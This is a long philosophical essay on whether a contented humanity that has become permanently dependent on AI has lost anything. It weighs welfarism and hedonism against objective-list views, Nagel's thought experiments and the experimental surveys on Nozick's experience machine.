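# Has a contented humanity that depends on AI lost anything? The welfarist case and the replies to it

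## What does it mean to say that a contented, dependent humanity has lost nothing?

Contented dependence is a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligence permanently provides for a satisfied humanity. AI systems grow the food, treat the sick, run the courts and do any science that is still done. People enjoy their lives but could not take any of this work back. Writers on AI risk tend to count such a future as bad. The welfarist case against that judgment rests on welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of those in it. Well-being, or welfare, means how good a life is for the person who lives it. If welfarism is right and these people's lives go well, humanity has lost nothing.

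The argument is easiest to judge in a case whose details favour it. Suppose that the AI's care is reliable and permanent, so it never breaks down, turns on people or stops looking after them. People enjoy their days, get most of what they want and would call their lives good if asked. They have also lost their skills and their control. They may still hold elections, but the results decide nothing important, and no one alive understands the power grid. Their surroundings, friends and children are all real, unlike those of a person in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives her any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank.

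This case is hypothetical. A reader may well doubt that AI would ever look after people so dependably, but that is a doubt about how likely the case is. An objection that still holds when the care is perfect is an objection to dependence itself.

### The worry behind the case

AI safety researchers call the loss of skill and control enfeeblement. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed it among the speculative hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). They described know-how eroding as people increasingly hand important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself. They compared the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which robots wait on humans who have forgotten how to do things for themselves.

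Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe how this could happen without AI seizing power. Firms replace workers with AI because their rivals do. Society's problems become faster-moving and more complicated, partly because of AI, and the only workable response is to rely on AI still more. People then have little reason to learn anything difficult, and the knowledge of how civilisation works is lost. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that each step can be a rational choice for the person who takes it, even though the steps together become practically impossible to reverse.

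Part of the usual objection to dependence, even when people are well looked after, is instrumental. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, pointed out that people with weakened judgement might mismanage the hazardous technologies they had inherited, and so cause some other disaster. This reason does not apply under the stipulations, since the AI manages the reactors and the pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason, which the stipulations do not remove. They allow that society might provide for everyone who has lost a job, but still conclude that a wholly dependent humanity "is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control". They give no argument for this claim, which a welfarist would want to contest.

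Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the most developed version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and that once AI can fill those roles, much of the pressure on these systems to serve human interests disappears. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy. Contented dependence is the extreme case of relative disempowerment, with a guarantee that it never becomes absolute.

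Kulveit and colleagues think nobody would have that guarantee. The welfarist case therefore doesn't dispute their main prediction, which a welfarist could share and find alarming. It does challenge their further claim about the economy that losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life never fell below current levels. They are less sure of this elsewhere. On culture, they write that relative disempowerment is "not obviously bad in and of itself", and they worry instead about harmful drift that people could no longer correct. They also define an aligned society as one that satisfies what humans want. A contented, dependent society could fit that definition very well, so an objection to it would need some other basis.

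### Well-being and the theories of it

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is merely useful to her. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of wealth, which is worth having only for what it brings. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, also separates well-being from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting. A donation to charity may be morally good and may help its recipients, but whether it is good for the donor remains an open question. The complaint about contented dependence could therefore mean that people are worse off, which is a claim about well-being, or that something valuable has gone out of the world, which may not be.

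Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, and many count only informed desires, those she would have with full information and clear reasoning. Crisp traces the popularity of desire theories to welfare economics, where economists could not measure pleasure but could observe choices and infer preferences from them. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

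*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for replacing this three-way division of theories with a more expansive one, and Crisp grants that the division partly reflects the order in which debates happened to arise. It is good enough here, because the welfarist case depends on whether anything is good for a person besides her own pleasures and the satisfaction of her desires, and the three families disagree about that.

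"Satisfied" can mean being in a pleasant mood, getting what one wants, or judging one's life as a whole favourably. Many social scientists measure the last of these. In a working paper, the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories are not a fourth kind of theory, because they are indistinguishable from a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life overall. It also rejects such theories as implausible. People in contented dependence are satisfied in all three senses, so neither a hedonist nor a desire theorist can object that the stipulation leaves out what they care about.

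### The argument in steps

1. Only well-being matters: the value of an outcome depends on nothing except how well the lives in it go for those who live them.
2. Well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain (the hedonist version), or of fulfilled desire (the desire version).
3. People in contented dependence have as much pleasure, or as much fulfilled desire, as people had before.
4. So nothing has been lost.

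Philosophers have defended the first two steps, mostly one at a time. Moore and Crisp (1996), in *Welfarism in moral theory*, took welfarism to be the claim that individual well-being is the only thing that fundamentally matters morally, and argued that four well-known lines of criticism of it fail. Crisp defended hedonism in his 2006 book, so he has argued for both steps, a decade apart. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, comes close to accepting both together. He presents welfare as the only basic ethical value and connects it closely with happiness or life satisfaction. But he rejects both hedonism and desire theories, so he accepts step 2 only if the Happier Lives Institute is right that life satisfaction is the same thing as desire satisfaction.

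These are all theories of welfare in general. One can infer the conclusion about a humanity in the care of AI by adding step 3 to them, but it would be unfair to credit that conclusion to Sumner, Moore or Crisp.

Welfarism does not require adding up well-being without regard to who has it. Crisp notes that egalitarians can also claim the label, since a concern for the worse off is still a concern with how people fare. So step 3 should cover everyone, with no group made to suffer for the contentment of the rest. The philosopher Aaron Smuts distinguishes the thesis that welfare is the only intrinsic good from the narrower thesis that it is the only *morally relevant* good. Someone who accepts just the narrower thesis can agree that the end of human science destroyed something of value but deny that the loss has any moral weight. Step 1 must therefore state the broader thesis to support the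 conclusion that nothing has been lost.

### Where the critics get off

A critic who denies step 1 says that some things matter even when they make nobody's life better. Crisp asks his readers to imagine a world that contains nothing but a stunning Vermeer. Anyone who thinks this world has value, even with no one there to see the painting, has rejected welfarism, at least in its broader form. Human self-government might be valuable in the same way, in which case its disappearance would be a loss even if no individual were worse off. Smuts argues instead that what makes a life good for the person who lives it differs from what makes it worth living, and that this difference undercuts one of welfarism's main supports. All such critics face the difficulty of explaining why we should care about a value that does no one any good. Crisp himself finds it "very tempting" to think that well-being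 is all that can matter morally in the end.

The objective list theorist can avoid that difficulty. She can accept that only well-being matters and deny step 2, because she thinks well-being includes more than pleasure and fulfilled desire. If knowledge is on her list, people who no longer understand anything difficult are worse off for it, however cheerful they are. Some philosophers put autonomy on the list, and count living one's own life in an informed and reflective way as a good in itself. Others, known as perfectionists, explain the whole list by saying that its items perfect human nature, which would make the decay of human abilities a harm almost by definition. So a strict welfarist can still think contented dependence is a disaster. The label "welfarist case" makes it easy to confuse welfarism with hedonism.

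When Hendrycks and colleagues say that a dependent humanity is not flourishing, they are most naturally read as denying step 2. In *Positive Alignment*, a proposal to design AI that actively supports human flourishing, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) draw on an account of flourishing that includes health, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships as well as life satisfaction. They also warn against AI that treats well-being as a single objective to maximise, when it is a domain "in which persons author their own lives". They are writing about AI design and do not argue for a theory of welfare, but someone who shared their outlook would resist step 2.

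Objective list theory also implies something hard to accept, that a contented person's life is going worse for him because he lacks something he neither wants nor would enjoy. Opponents call this elitist, and Crisp replies that a theory can be elitist and true. A hybrid theory avoids this implication by holding that goods such as knowledge benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. The hybrid theorist can still say that a life with knowledge and the enjoyment of it would have been better for the contented person, so she too rejects step 2.

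Step 3 looks safe, because the stipulations nearly guarantee it. Psychologists may question whether people would stay content with nothing they needed to do, and if they would not, the case never arises. A philosophical objection affects only the desire version. Suppose a woman in this future wants some influence on how her city is run. She votes and the AI thanks her, but her vote changes nothing, and she never finds out. A hedonist sees no shortfall, since she feels just as she would if it had counted. A desire theorist has to say that her desire went unfulfilled, because she wanted influence and not the feeling of it. So step 3 holds in the desire version only if people no longer want to run their world, which raises the question of how they stopped wanting it.

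### Lost, compared with what?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is broader than they support. Step 3 compares contented people with people "before", but "lost" can also imply other comparisons. Suppose the average person's well-being today is 5 on an invented scale. AI then makes people rich while they still run things, and their well-being rises to 8. Their skills and control gradually decline, but they remain contented and stay at 8 for good. Suppose also that people could have taken another path from the start, keeping their abilities, using AI to fix most of what still troubled them, and reaching 10.

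Compared with life today, nobody has lost anything. The average person is 3 points better off, and the welfarist's case is easy to make because life today contains so much poverty, illness and grief.

On the welfarist view, people who are as content after coming to depend on AI as they were before have lost nothing, though they would have lost something if their contentment had settled at a lower level. This comparison applies only to people who lived through the change, who had skills and a say in decisions and gave them up. Their great-grandchildren never had either, so they cannot have lost them. One could reply that humanity had them and lost them. Philosophers have begun to discuss whether a group can have well-being of its own, and a welfarist who thinks it can could also ask whether humanity's well-being has fallen.

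Compared with the best future that was open to them, these people are each 2 points short, and because the arrangement is permanent, they always will be. Welfarists, including hedonists, should object to this, because they hold that well-being is all that matters and these people will never have well-being they could have had. The scores are made up, though. Perhaps people who govern themselves are anxious and quarrelsome, the other path would have peaked at 7, and contented dependence was the best future available. Welfarists could then say that people had lost nothing by this comparison either, but they would be relying on a factual claim about what makes people happy, which none of the four steps contains.

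Kulveit and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that quality of life need not fall below today's. They locate the loss in humanity's potential, meaning what it could otherwise have done with its resources. If they think that potential is valuable because of the good lives it would have contained, a welfarist can agree and dispute only the size of the loss. If they think it is valuable even where no one would have been better off, they are denying step 1.

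## Why does a hedonist see no loss?

Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for people. On this view, losing skills and control to AI makes a person's life worse only if it leaves them with less pleasure or more pain. Crisp, in a 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, adds that pleasurable experiences are good only because they are pleasurable. A hedonist can therefore count physics and self-government among the good things in a life, but only for the enjoyment they bring. If people come to enjoy something else just as much, they are no worse off.

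### Sidgwick's argument

Jeremy Bentham, who gave hedonism its classic form, made little effort to prove it. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he remarked that people already reason as hedonists whenever they see their own interest clearly, valuing an estate, for example, for the pleasures it will bring them and the pains it will spare them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick did argue for hedonism, by elimination, in *The Methods of Ethics*.

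Bodily processes, considered as mere movements of matter, seem to Sidgwick neither good nor bad, so he concludes that whatever is good in a human life must lie in consciousness. Since painful consciousness is not desirable, the good must be desirable consciousness. He then asks whether anything in consciousness besides feeling could be good in itself. When he considers an act of knowing apart from the feeling that comes with it and the truth of what the person knows, it seems neutral to him. He finds the same with acts of will.

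The remaining candidates are relations between a mind and the world, such as the truth of a belief or the freedom of a choice. Sidgwick admits that people sometimes prefer these to pleasure, and one of his examples comes close to contented dependence. A man may choose poverty and freedom over "a life of luxurious servitude" because he hates having his will subject to someone else's, even though he expects to enjoy the servitude more.

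Sidgwick has two answers to this man. The first is that, on calm reflection, we can justify the importance we give to freedom or knowledge only by what they do for the happiness of sentient beings. The second is that common opinion seems to agree, since people praise these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He finds it paradoxical to suppose that people would still want any degree of freedom if they were certain that it did nothing for the general happiness. As stipulated, the case of contented dependence comes close to giving them that certainty. He adds that he knows of no principle other than happiness for weighing truth against beauty, or either of them against happiness.

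Sidgwick also has an explanation for why hedonism feels wrong. People who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it than people who care about truth, virtue and freedom for their own sakes. On this account, sensible people would value self-government for itself, and would go on valuing it after it had stopped making anyone happier. Their unease about contented dependence would then be a useful habit applied to a case it does not fit.

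In the chapter on hedonism in *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that Sidgwick had not put the question fairly. Sidgwick has to show that happiness is the only good, but his reflections show at most that truth and freedom are worth nothing without it. One can agree that freedom nobody enjoys is worthless and still think that a person who enjoys her freedom is better off than one who gets equal enjoyment without freedom. Crisp's draft runs into the same difficulty. He describes a woman who writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries but enjoys none of it, and he doubts that her life has any value for her. He asks those who think that enjoyment and appreciation are good in combination why appreciation, if it adds to welfare alongside enjoyment, cannot add to welfare alone. But many things are good only in combination, as salt improves a stew but is unpleasant to eat by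 itself. The elimination argument makes a good case that a life needs enjoyment to be good for the person living it, but for the further claim that it needs nothing else, Sidgwick relies mostly on his readers sharing his judgement.

### A feeling or an attitude

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, and the answer affects how much of it contented people have. Lying in the sun and solving a crossword clue do not seem to share any sensation, which suggests that pleasure is not a single sensation, as sweetness is. Sidgwick found nothing common to all pleasures except that the person having the feeling takes it, at the time, to be desirable. Fred Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* (1997), wrote that the supposed feeling of "pleasure itself" does not exist.

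Feldman's hedonism concerns attitudinal pleasure, the state of enjoying something or being pleased about it. Shur's *What is Good for Spock?* compares it to hope, fear and belief, and contrasts it with sensory pleasure, which a person feels the way she feels warmth. On Feldman's view, according to a review of his *Pleasure and the Good Life*, a sensation is a sensory pleasure only because the person who has it is pleased to be having it, and the good it does her depends on how intensely she is pleased.

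Crisp has defended both kinds of account. In the 2003 draft, an enjoyable experience is one that the subject wants, while she is having it, because of how it feels. In the published article, *Hedonism reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) returns to the older view that enjoyment is a matter of how the experience itself feels. In his book of the same year, *Reasons and the Good*, he compares enjoyment to colour. Red and blue look nothing alike, yet both are colours, and warmth and sweetness can likewise be two different ways of feeling enjoyable. Heathwood, in a review of the book, objects that a sensation can stay the same while the pleasure goes. After her hundredth glass, a professional wine taster may enjoy nothing and still tell the wines apart. An attitude account easily explains the wine taster's case, but Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure need not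 feel like anything.

A man in contented dependence might sit on his porch every evening, feeling nothing very strongly but deeply glad that his children are safe. He has only a little pleasure if pleasure is a feeling, but he may have a great deal if it is an attitude, as Feldman holds. A quiet life therefore tends to do better on Feldman's account.

### Adding it up

Bentham listed seven things to consider in valuing a pleasure or pain: its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, its chance of leading to more of the same, its chance of not leading to the opposite, and the number of people it affects. He adds up the pleasures, subtracts the pains, and repeats this for each person affected. When one compares two complete lives, only intensity and duration remain, because certainty and nearness matter only to someone looking ahead, and the later effects are already counted in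 the total.

On Sidgwick's scale, a neutral feeling counts as zero and pain as a negative quantity, and a weaker pleasure can match a stronger one if it lasts long enough. The table applies this scale to three invented lives of 80 years, giving each year one average level.

| Life | Years at each level | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Striving | 20 at +8, 40 at +3, 20 at −4 | 200 |
| Contented | 80 at +4 | 320 |
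| Mildly contented | 80 at +2 | 160 |

The striving person has triumphs that the other two never come close to, but she also has twenty bad years of failure, illness and grief, which take 80 points off her total. The contented person never rises above half the striving person's best level, yet finishes 120 points ahead of her. The mildly contented person finishes 40 points behind her. A steady 2.5 would match her total, so the hedonist's verdict depends on where contentment falls on the scale, which we can't tell from the word "contented" alone.

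Contentment might not be very pleasant. Epicurus held that freedom from pain is already the highest pleasure, and if he were right, any untroubled life would be as good as a life can get. Sidgwick rejects this as contrary to common experience. Crisp points out that a stone has no negative feelings either, and he doubts that being satisfied with one's life is good in itself unless the satisfaction is also a positive feeling. Someone could therefore truthfully report being satisfied on a survey while living barely above zero. Sidgwick thought ordinary life was better than that. He wrote that for a healthy person free of pain and tiresome work, everyday activities are a frequent source of "moderate pleasures", which alternate with nearly neutral states. Contented dependence is close to this description, which suggests a life that is pleasant but well short of a steady +4. So the contentment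 of these people isn't enough to establish step 3 of the welfarist case, that they have as much pleasure as people had before.

The totals in the table are illustrations, because nobody can measure such levels directly. Sidgwick conceded that experience cannot confirm the assumption that every pleasure has a definite degree, since we generally have to compare a present feeling with others that we only imagine.

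A longer life can also make up for milder pleasure. If AI medicine kept the mildly contented person alive to 120, her total would be 240, more than the striver's. Crisp gives a well-known extreme example. An angel offers a soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, 77 years of success and good cheer, or the life of an oyster, which feels something like floating very drunk in a warm bath but can last as long as the soul likes. If pleasure simply adds up, a long enough oyster life must be better. Crisp resists this by suggesting that a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* might judge that no amount of lemonade-drinking could be as enjoyable as the novel. Heathwood finds it almost inconceivable that a psychological quantity could behave like this, and thinks such a reader must mean that the novel was more important to her, or better. He seems to be right, and a hedonist who counts only the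 amount of pleasure, without ranking some kinds above others as John Stuart Mill did, should accept that a long enough mild life is better than a shorter, more intensely pleasant one.

In the draft, Crisp accepts a related result. If the angel changed the soul's desires until it intensely wanted the oyster's sensations, the oyster's life could be better for the soul than Haydn's, because on the draft's account of enjoyment, wanting an experience more means enjoying it more. By the same reasoning, an AI that strengthened people's liking for uneventful days would improve their lives, even if the days themselves stayed the same.

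### The contented infant

On a careful hedonist view, losing an ability is no loss to a person if she has as much pleasure without it as she would have had with it, whether or not she notices. Bentham included "loss" in a list of other names for pain, which might suggest that a loss must be felt, but hedonists can also count, as Sidgwick did, the pleasures that people would otherwise have enjoyed. Someone can miss out on those without ever finding out.

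Nagel (1970), in *Death*, gives a case that tests the hedonist's view. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he is free from care. Nagel expects most people to think this a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself, even though he doesn't mind. Yet he is in the same condition as when he was three months old, and nobody pitied him then. Nagel explains the difference by considering the person he was and the person he could be now. He concludes that most good and bad fortune belongs to a person with a history and possibilities, and that the person's condition at a given moment doesn't always show it.

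A hedonist can agree that the man is unfortunate. Suppose he was injured at 30 and would otherwise have lived another 50 years at an average of +2.5, for a total of 125. In an infant's condition he lives those years at +1, for a total of 50, so he has lost 75 points of pleasure whether or not he knows it. But if his days after the injury were also worth +2.5, the hedonist would have to say that the injury did him no harm, and at +3 that it did him good. Nagel does not say how pleasant the man's days are, but for him the catastrophe is the cancelled adult development, so more pleasure would hardly undo it. A hedonist could reply that we find it hard to imagine a full stomach and a dry nappy being worth +3, and that we pity the man because we unconsciously assume a lower figure. That may explain some of the pity, but many people would probably still pity him if a doctor assured them that he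 was having a wonderful time.

The hedonist's account of the injured man also weakens the simplest defence of contented dependence, that nobody in it minds, because he doesn't mind either. If his misfortune is missing the pleasure he would otherwise have had, a whole population could suffer the same misfortune while everyone in it called life good. To find out whether it had, we would need the earlier comparison with a future in which people kept their abilities, and the population's contentment can't settle that. The injured man's friends can see what has become of him, but no human being would be left to notice if everyone declined together.

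People in contented dependence have lost far less than Nagel's injured man, since they still talk, fall in love and bring up children. After a few generations, most of them will never have had the lost abilities, and Nagel's essay gives reasons both for and against calling that a misfortune. He says that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would be none for a man if all humans were naturally blind. But he also doubts that a thing stops being bad because it is normal. If everyone were bound to die after six months of agony, the prospect would be just as unpleasant. A girl born into contented dependence has an ordinary human brain and could have become an engineer if anyone had taught her. Judged by her possibilities, she seems closer to the injured man than to the mole, at least while humans keep the capacity to learn.

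A hedonist also cannot say that this girl has missed the pleasure of a history in which humanity kept control, because she would probably not exist in that history. Different couples would have met at different times, and Nagel observes that a child born substantially earlier than a given person would have been someone else. The hedonist can say only that the other history would have contained more pleasure. Some welfarists deny that this makes her world worse, because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

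### Friends who secretly despise her

Nagel also describes a man whose friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. He never finds out and never suffers for it. If he is also contented, and his days feel exactly as they would with real friends, a hedonist has to say that his life is going just as well for him.

Hedonists can try to explain why this sounds wrong. In real life, friends who despise someone stop visiting her when she is ill, and sooner or later one of them lets something slip. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that we unconsciously match an imagined case to the most similar real experiences, which bring in features that the case leaves out. Nobody has experienced a betrayal that was certain to have no effects, so our reaction to this one may really be a reaction to ordinary betrayals.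 That is a fair reason to trust the reaction less, though it does not show that the reaction is mistaken.

Nagel has a further argument that is harder for the hedonist to answer. If the woman found out, she would be miserable, and the natural explanation is that it is bad to have friends like that. A hedonist has to reverse this and say that the betrayal is bad because finding out makes her miserable. Sidgwick's remarks on aiming at pleasure suggest a better reply. People enjoy friendship fully only if they care about their friends for more than the enjoyment, and anyone who cares in that way will be hurt to learn that her friends do not care about her. So the hedonist can explain why she would be hurt, but he cannot agree with her that the past ten years were worse for her than she thought, which is surely part of what would upset her.

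A hedonist who rejected step 1 could soften the verdict by saying that the friends' contempt is bad, though not bad for her. A hedonist who accepts step 1 has to find no loss in her case, or in that of the voter who never learns that her vote changes nothing.

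## What do people's reactions to the experience machine show?

Someone in Robert Nozick's experience machine is mistaken about nearly all of her life, while the woman with the false friends is mistaken about only one part. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate the brain of a person in a tank so that she felt she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, she would believe it was all real. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside and look after them.

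Nozick expected his readers to refuse the machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as though we are doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had spent years in the tank was brave or kind. And the machine would confine us to a reality no deeper than its makers could construct.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick closed some loopholes in the thought experiment. The user could now plug in for the rest of her life, with no memory of doing so, and trustworthy beings from another galaxy would provide the machines. He said the question was whether life in the tank would be the best possible life, or tie for best, as it could if only inner experience mattered, and not whether it was better than a life of torture. He also imagined everyone sharing one illusion in the same tank. He thought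 this might be less objectionable, since nobody would be alone in it, but he still objected.

### From refusing to rejecting hedonism

Readers have found different arguments in Nozick's four paragraphs, which Feldman (2011) likened to a Rorschach test in *What we learn from the experience machine*. The bluntest argument, that reality is valuable because most people value it, is invalid, since most people also value wealth, which is only a means. Lorenzo Buscicchi sets out a better version, an inference to the best explanation, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Most people would turn the machine down even though it offers more pleasure. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it is good for them. If it is, hedonism is false, and so is any other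 theory on which only states of mind count.

Philosophers long treated this as decisive. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, named 28 who had stated or implied that it was a knockdown refutation. But people might refuse for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They might expect the machine to break down, feel that they can't abandon their children, or dislike any change that large.

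Matthew Silverstein suggested that people's refusal to plug in might come from the pursuit of pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. Buscicchi replies that this assumes a theory of motivation that the refusals seem to contradict. He accepts a weaker version, that people may refuse because they dread the moment of plugging in, even though Nozick told them to disregard that dread.

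### Changing the question

Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer. He told undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, the result of a mix-up, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality if told nothing about their real lives, 13% if told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

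De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable service.

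Buscicchi compares the 13% who chose to leave the machine with the large majority who refuse Nozick's original offer, but doesn't mention that the 13% had been told they were really in prison, which is a good reason to stay in any machine. A better comparison is with the 54% who chose to leave when told nothing about their real lives. That is still well below the share who refuse to plug in, but De Brigard had only 24 students for each version, so the 54% was 13 people.

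Weijers looked for a version in which neither life was the status quo. In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Their explanations make that figure less impressive. By his count, about a third of them ignored a stipulation, for example by worrying that the machine wouldn't work properly, and 9% said coming out every two years would be depressing. He also discounted answers that called the machine scary or unnatural, which seems unfair, since its artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.

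Weijers then changed the scenario step by step. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), he reports that removing irrelevant details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking students to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12 more. Telling them that the stranger, Boris, had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more added another 12. About 55% of the 77 students given this last version said that Boris should choose the machine. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 43% to 66%, so the result doesn't show that most people would choose the machine for him. Small changes to the story can still change many people's answers.

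Hindriks and Douven tested a short version of Nozick's scenario in 2018, and 71% of people refused. When they offered a pill that would give the pleasure without the tank or the false world, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Buscicchi thinks the two results should not be compared, because someone who takes the pill still sees the world as it is and loses only the fit between her feelings and her situation. That difference is relevant to contented dependence because people were much more willing to accept artificial pleasure when they could keep the real world.

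Guido Löhr compared philosophers with laypeople and found little difference in how well they followed the story's stipulations. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that conflicted with the stipulations. One philosopher wrote that he could not ignore his dependants, although the story had dealt with that. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across versions of the story.

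### Leaving people behind

Basil Smith objected that the groups in De Brigard's study were too small and contained only students, and that De Brigard had given few details of his procedure. His more important objection was that someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows. She may stay because she loves those people, even though they are simulated, and that need not be an irrational attachment to the status quo. Smith ran his own version with a more varied sample from two countries and stressed that respondents would have to start again in reality. According to Weijers, 71% preferred the machine, compared with 59% in a comparable version of De Brigard's study.

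Smith's deepest objection, in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* (2012), was that surveys can't test the machine at all, because someone filling in a form doesn't feel what a person facing the real decision would feel. Smith allowed that surveys can test thought experiments that take little or no feeling to understand. Buscicchi answers that being calm may be an advantage, since the aim is to learn what is good for people, not to predict what they would do in a panic. That seems right about the question of value, but Smith's objection is still a concern when surveys are used to forecast whether people would accept a machine, or a life in an AI's care.

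Weijers tested the point about relationships. He offered 140 American online workers a permanent place in a machine that was far more enjoyable than ordinary life and contained no other real people, and told them to ignore the effects on family and friends. This time 42% accepted. He then told a second group of 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and that they would never meet them again, though the machine would simulate them. In this group 68% accepted. People who had felt depressed in the previous week, or were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to accept the first offer, but Weijers called this analysis "fishing" because he had tried many variables without correcting for it.

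The second result suggests that much of the value people place on reality comes from the people in it. Other things seem to matter too, since 32% would stay outside the machine even with nobody they knew.

### The same pleasure, in and out of the machine

A person can choose the machine and still reject hedonism. In Weijers's scenario, Boris would be much happier in the machine. Suppose someone thinks contact with reality is worth 20 points to Boris, on an invented scale, and the machine would give him 50 more points of pleasure. She will tell him to plug in, even though she thinks more than pleasure matters. Rowland (2017) made this objection to Weijers in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. De Brigard's results also fit it, since far more people chose the machine over a prison than over Monaco.

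Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 online workers. Of these, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's survey did not let people answer that it makes no difference, as a convinced hedonist would want to. Buscicchi thinks this severely undermines the study. However, Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most wrote that reality mattered in itself.

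Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a more troublesome objection to equal-pleasure comparisons, which they call the freebie problem. Someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should still choose reality for Boris, because she sees a 1% chance that it will do him some good and he loses no pleasure. We therefore learn almost nothing from her answer about how much she thinks reality is worth. To find that out, the choice of reality has to involve giving up some pleasure, as it did in Nozick's original.

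The table puts the versions in order of how many people favoured the machine.

| Experiment | Choice | Share for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rowland | For a stranger, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of the original | 29% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Far more enjoyment, but no real company | 42% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life unknown | 46% |
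| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | For a stranger with half his life in each, happier inside | 55% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Family and friends already in machines | 68% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in prison | 87% |

In the 2018 experiment, 58% of people refused far more pleasure, which nobody should have done if pleasure were all they cared about. But if people cared about reality above everything, they would have chosen prison. Most seem to value both and to trade one against the other. This is some evidence against hedonism, though much weaker evidence than the old 84% figure suggested, because people find it hard to set aside moral feeling and attachment to loved ones when told to.

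New experiments have been scarce since 2020. Buscicchi describes one with a different design, in which Inglis in 2021 asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being hooked up to a machine that gave constant, heroin-like pleasure with no simulated world. She asked whether this was a good future that we should want to bring about, and only 5.3% said yes. Of all these surveys, hers is the closest to the welfarist case, because it concerns a future for everyone. But her participants may have pictured the pleasure as boring or squalid, whereas people in contented dependence have friends, dinners and children. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the refusals to status quo bias, adds risk aversion as another reason, and points to people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

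### Would people born into dependence leave it?

Our dislike of contented dependence could also be status quo bias, since we run our own world now. Bostrom and Ord devised a test for this bias. They suggest asking anyone who thinks that changing some quantity would have bad consequences whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. Someone who says yes needs to explain why the present level happens to be the best one, since few of the possible levels can be. In their example, many people think that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, but hardly any of them would want to lower it.

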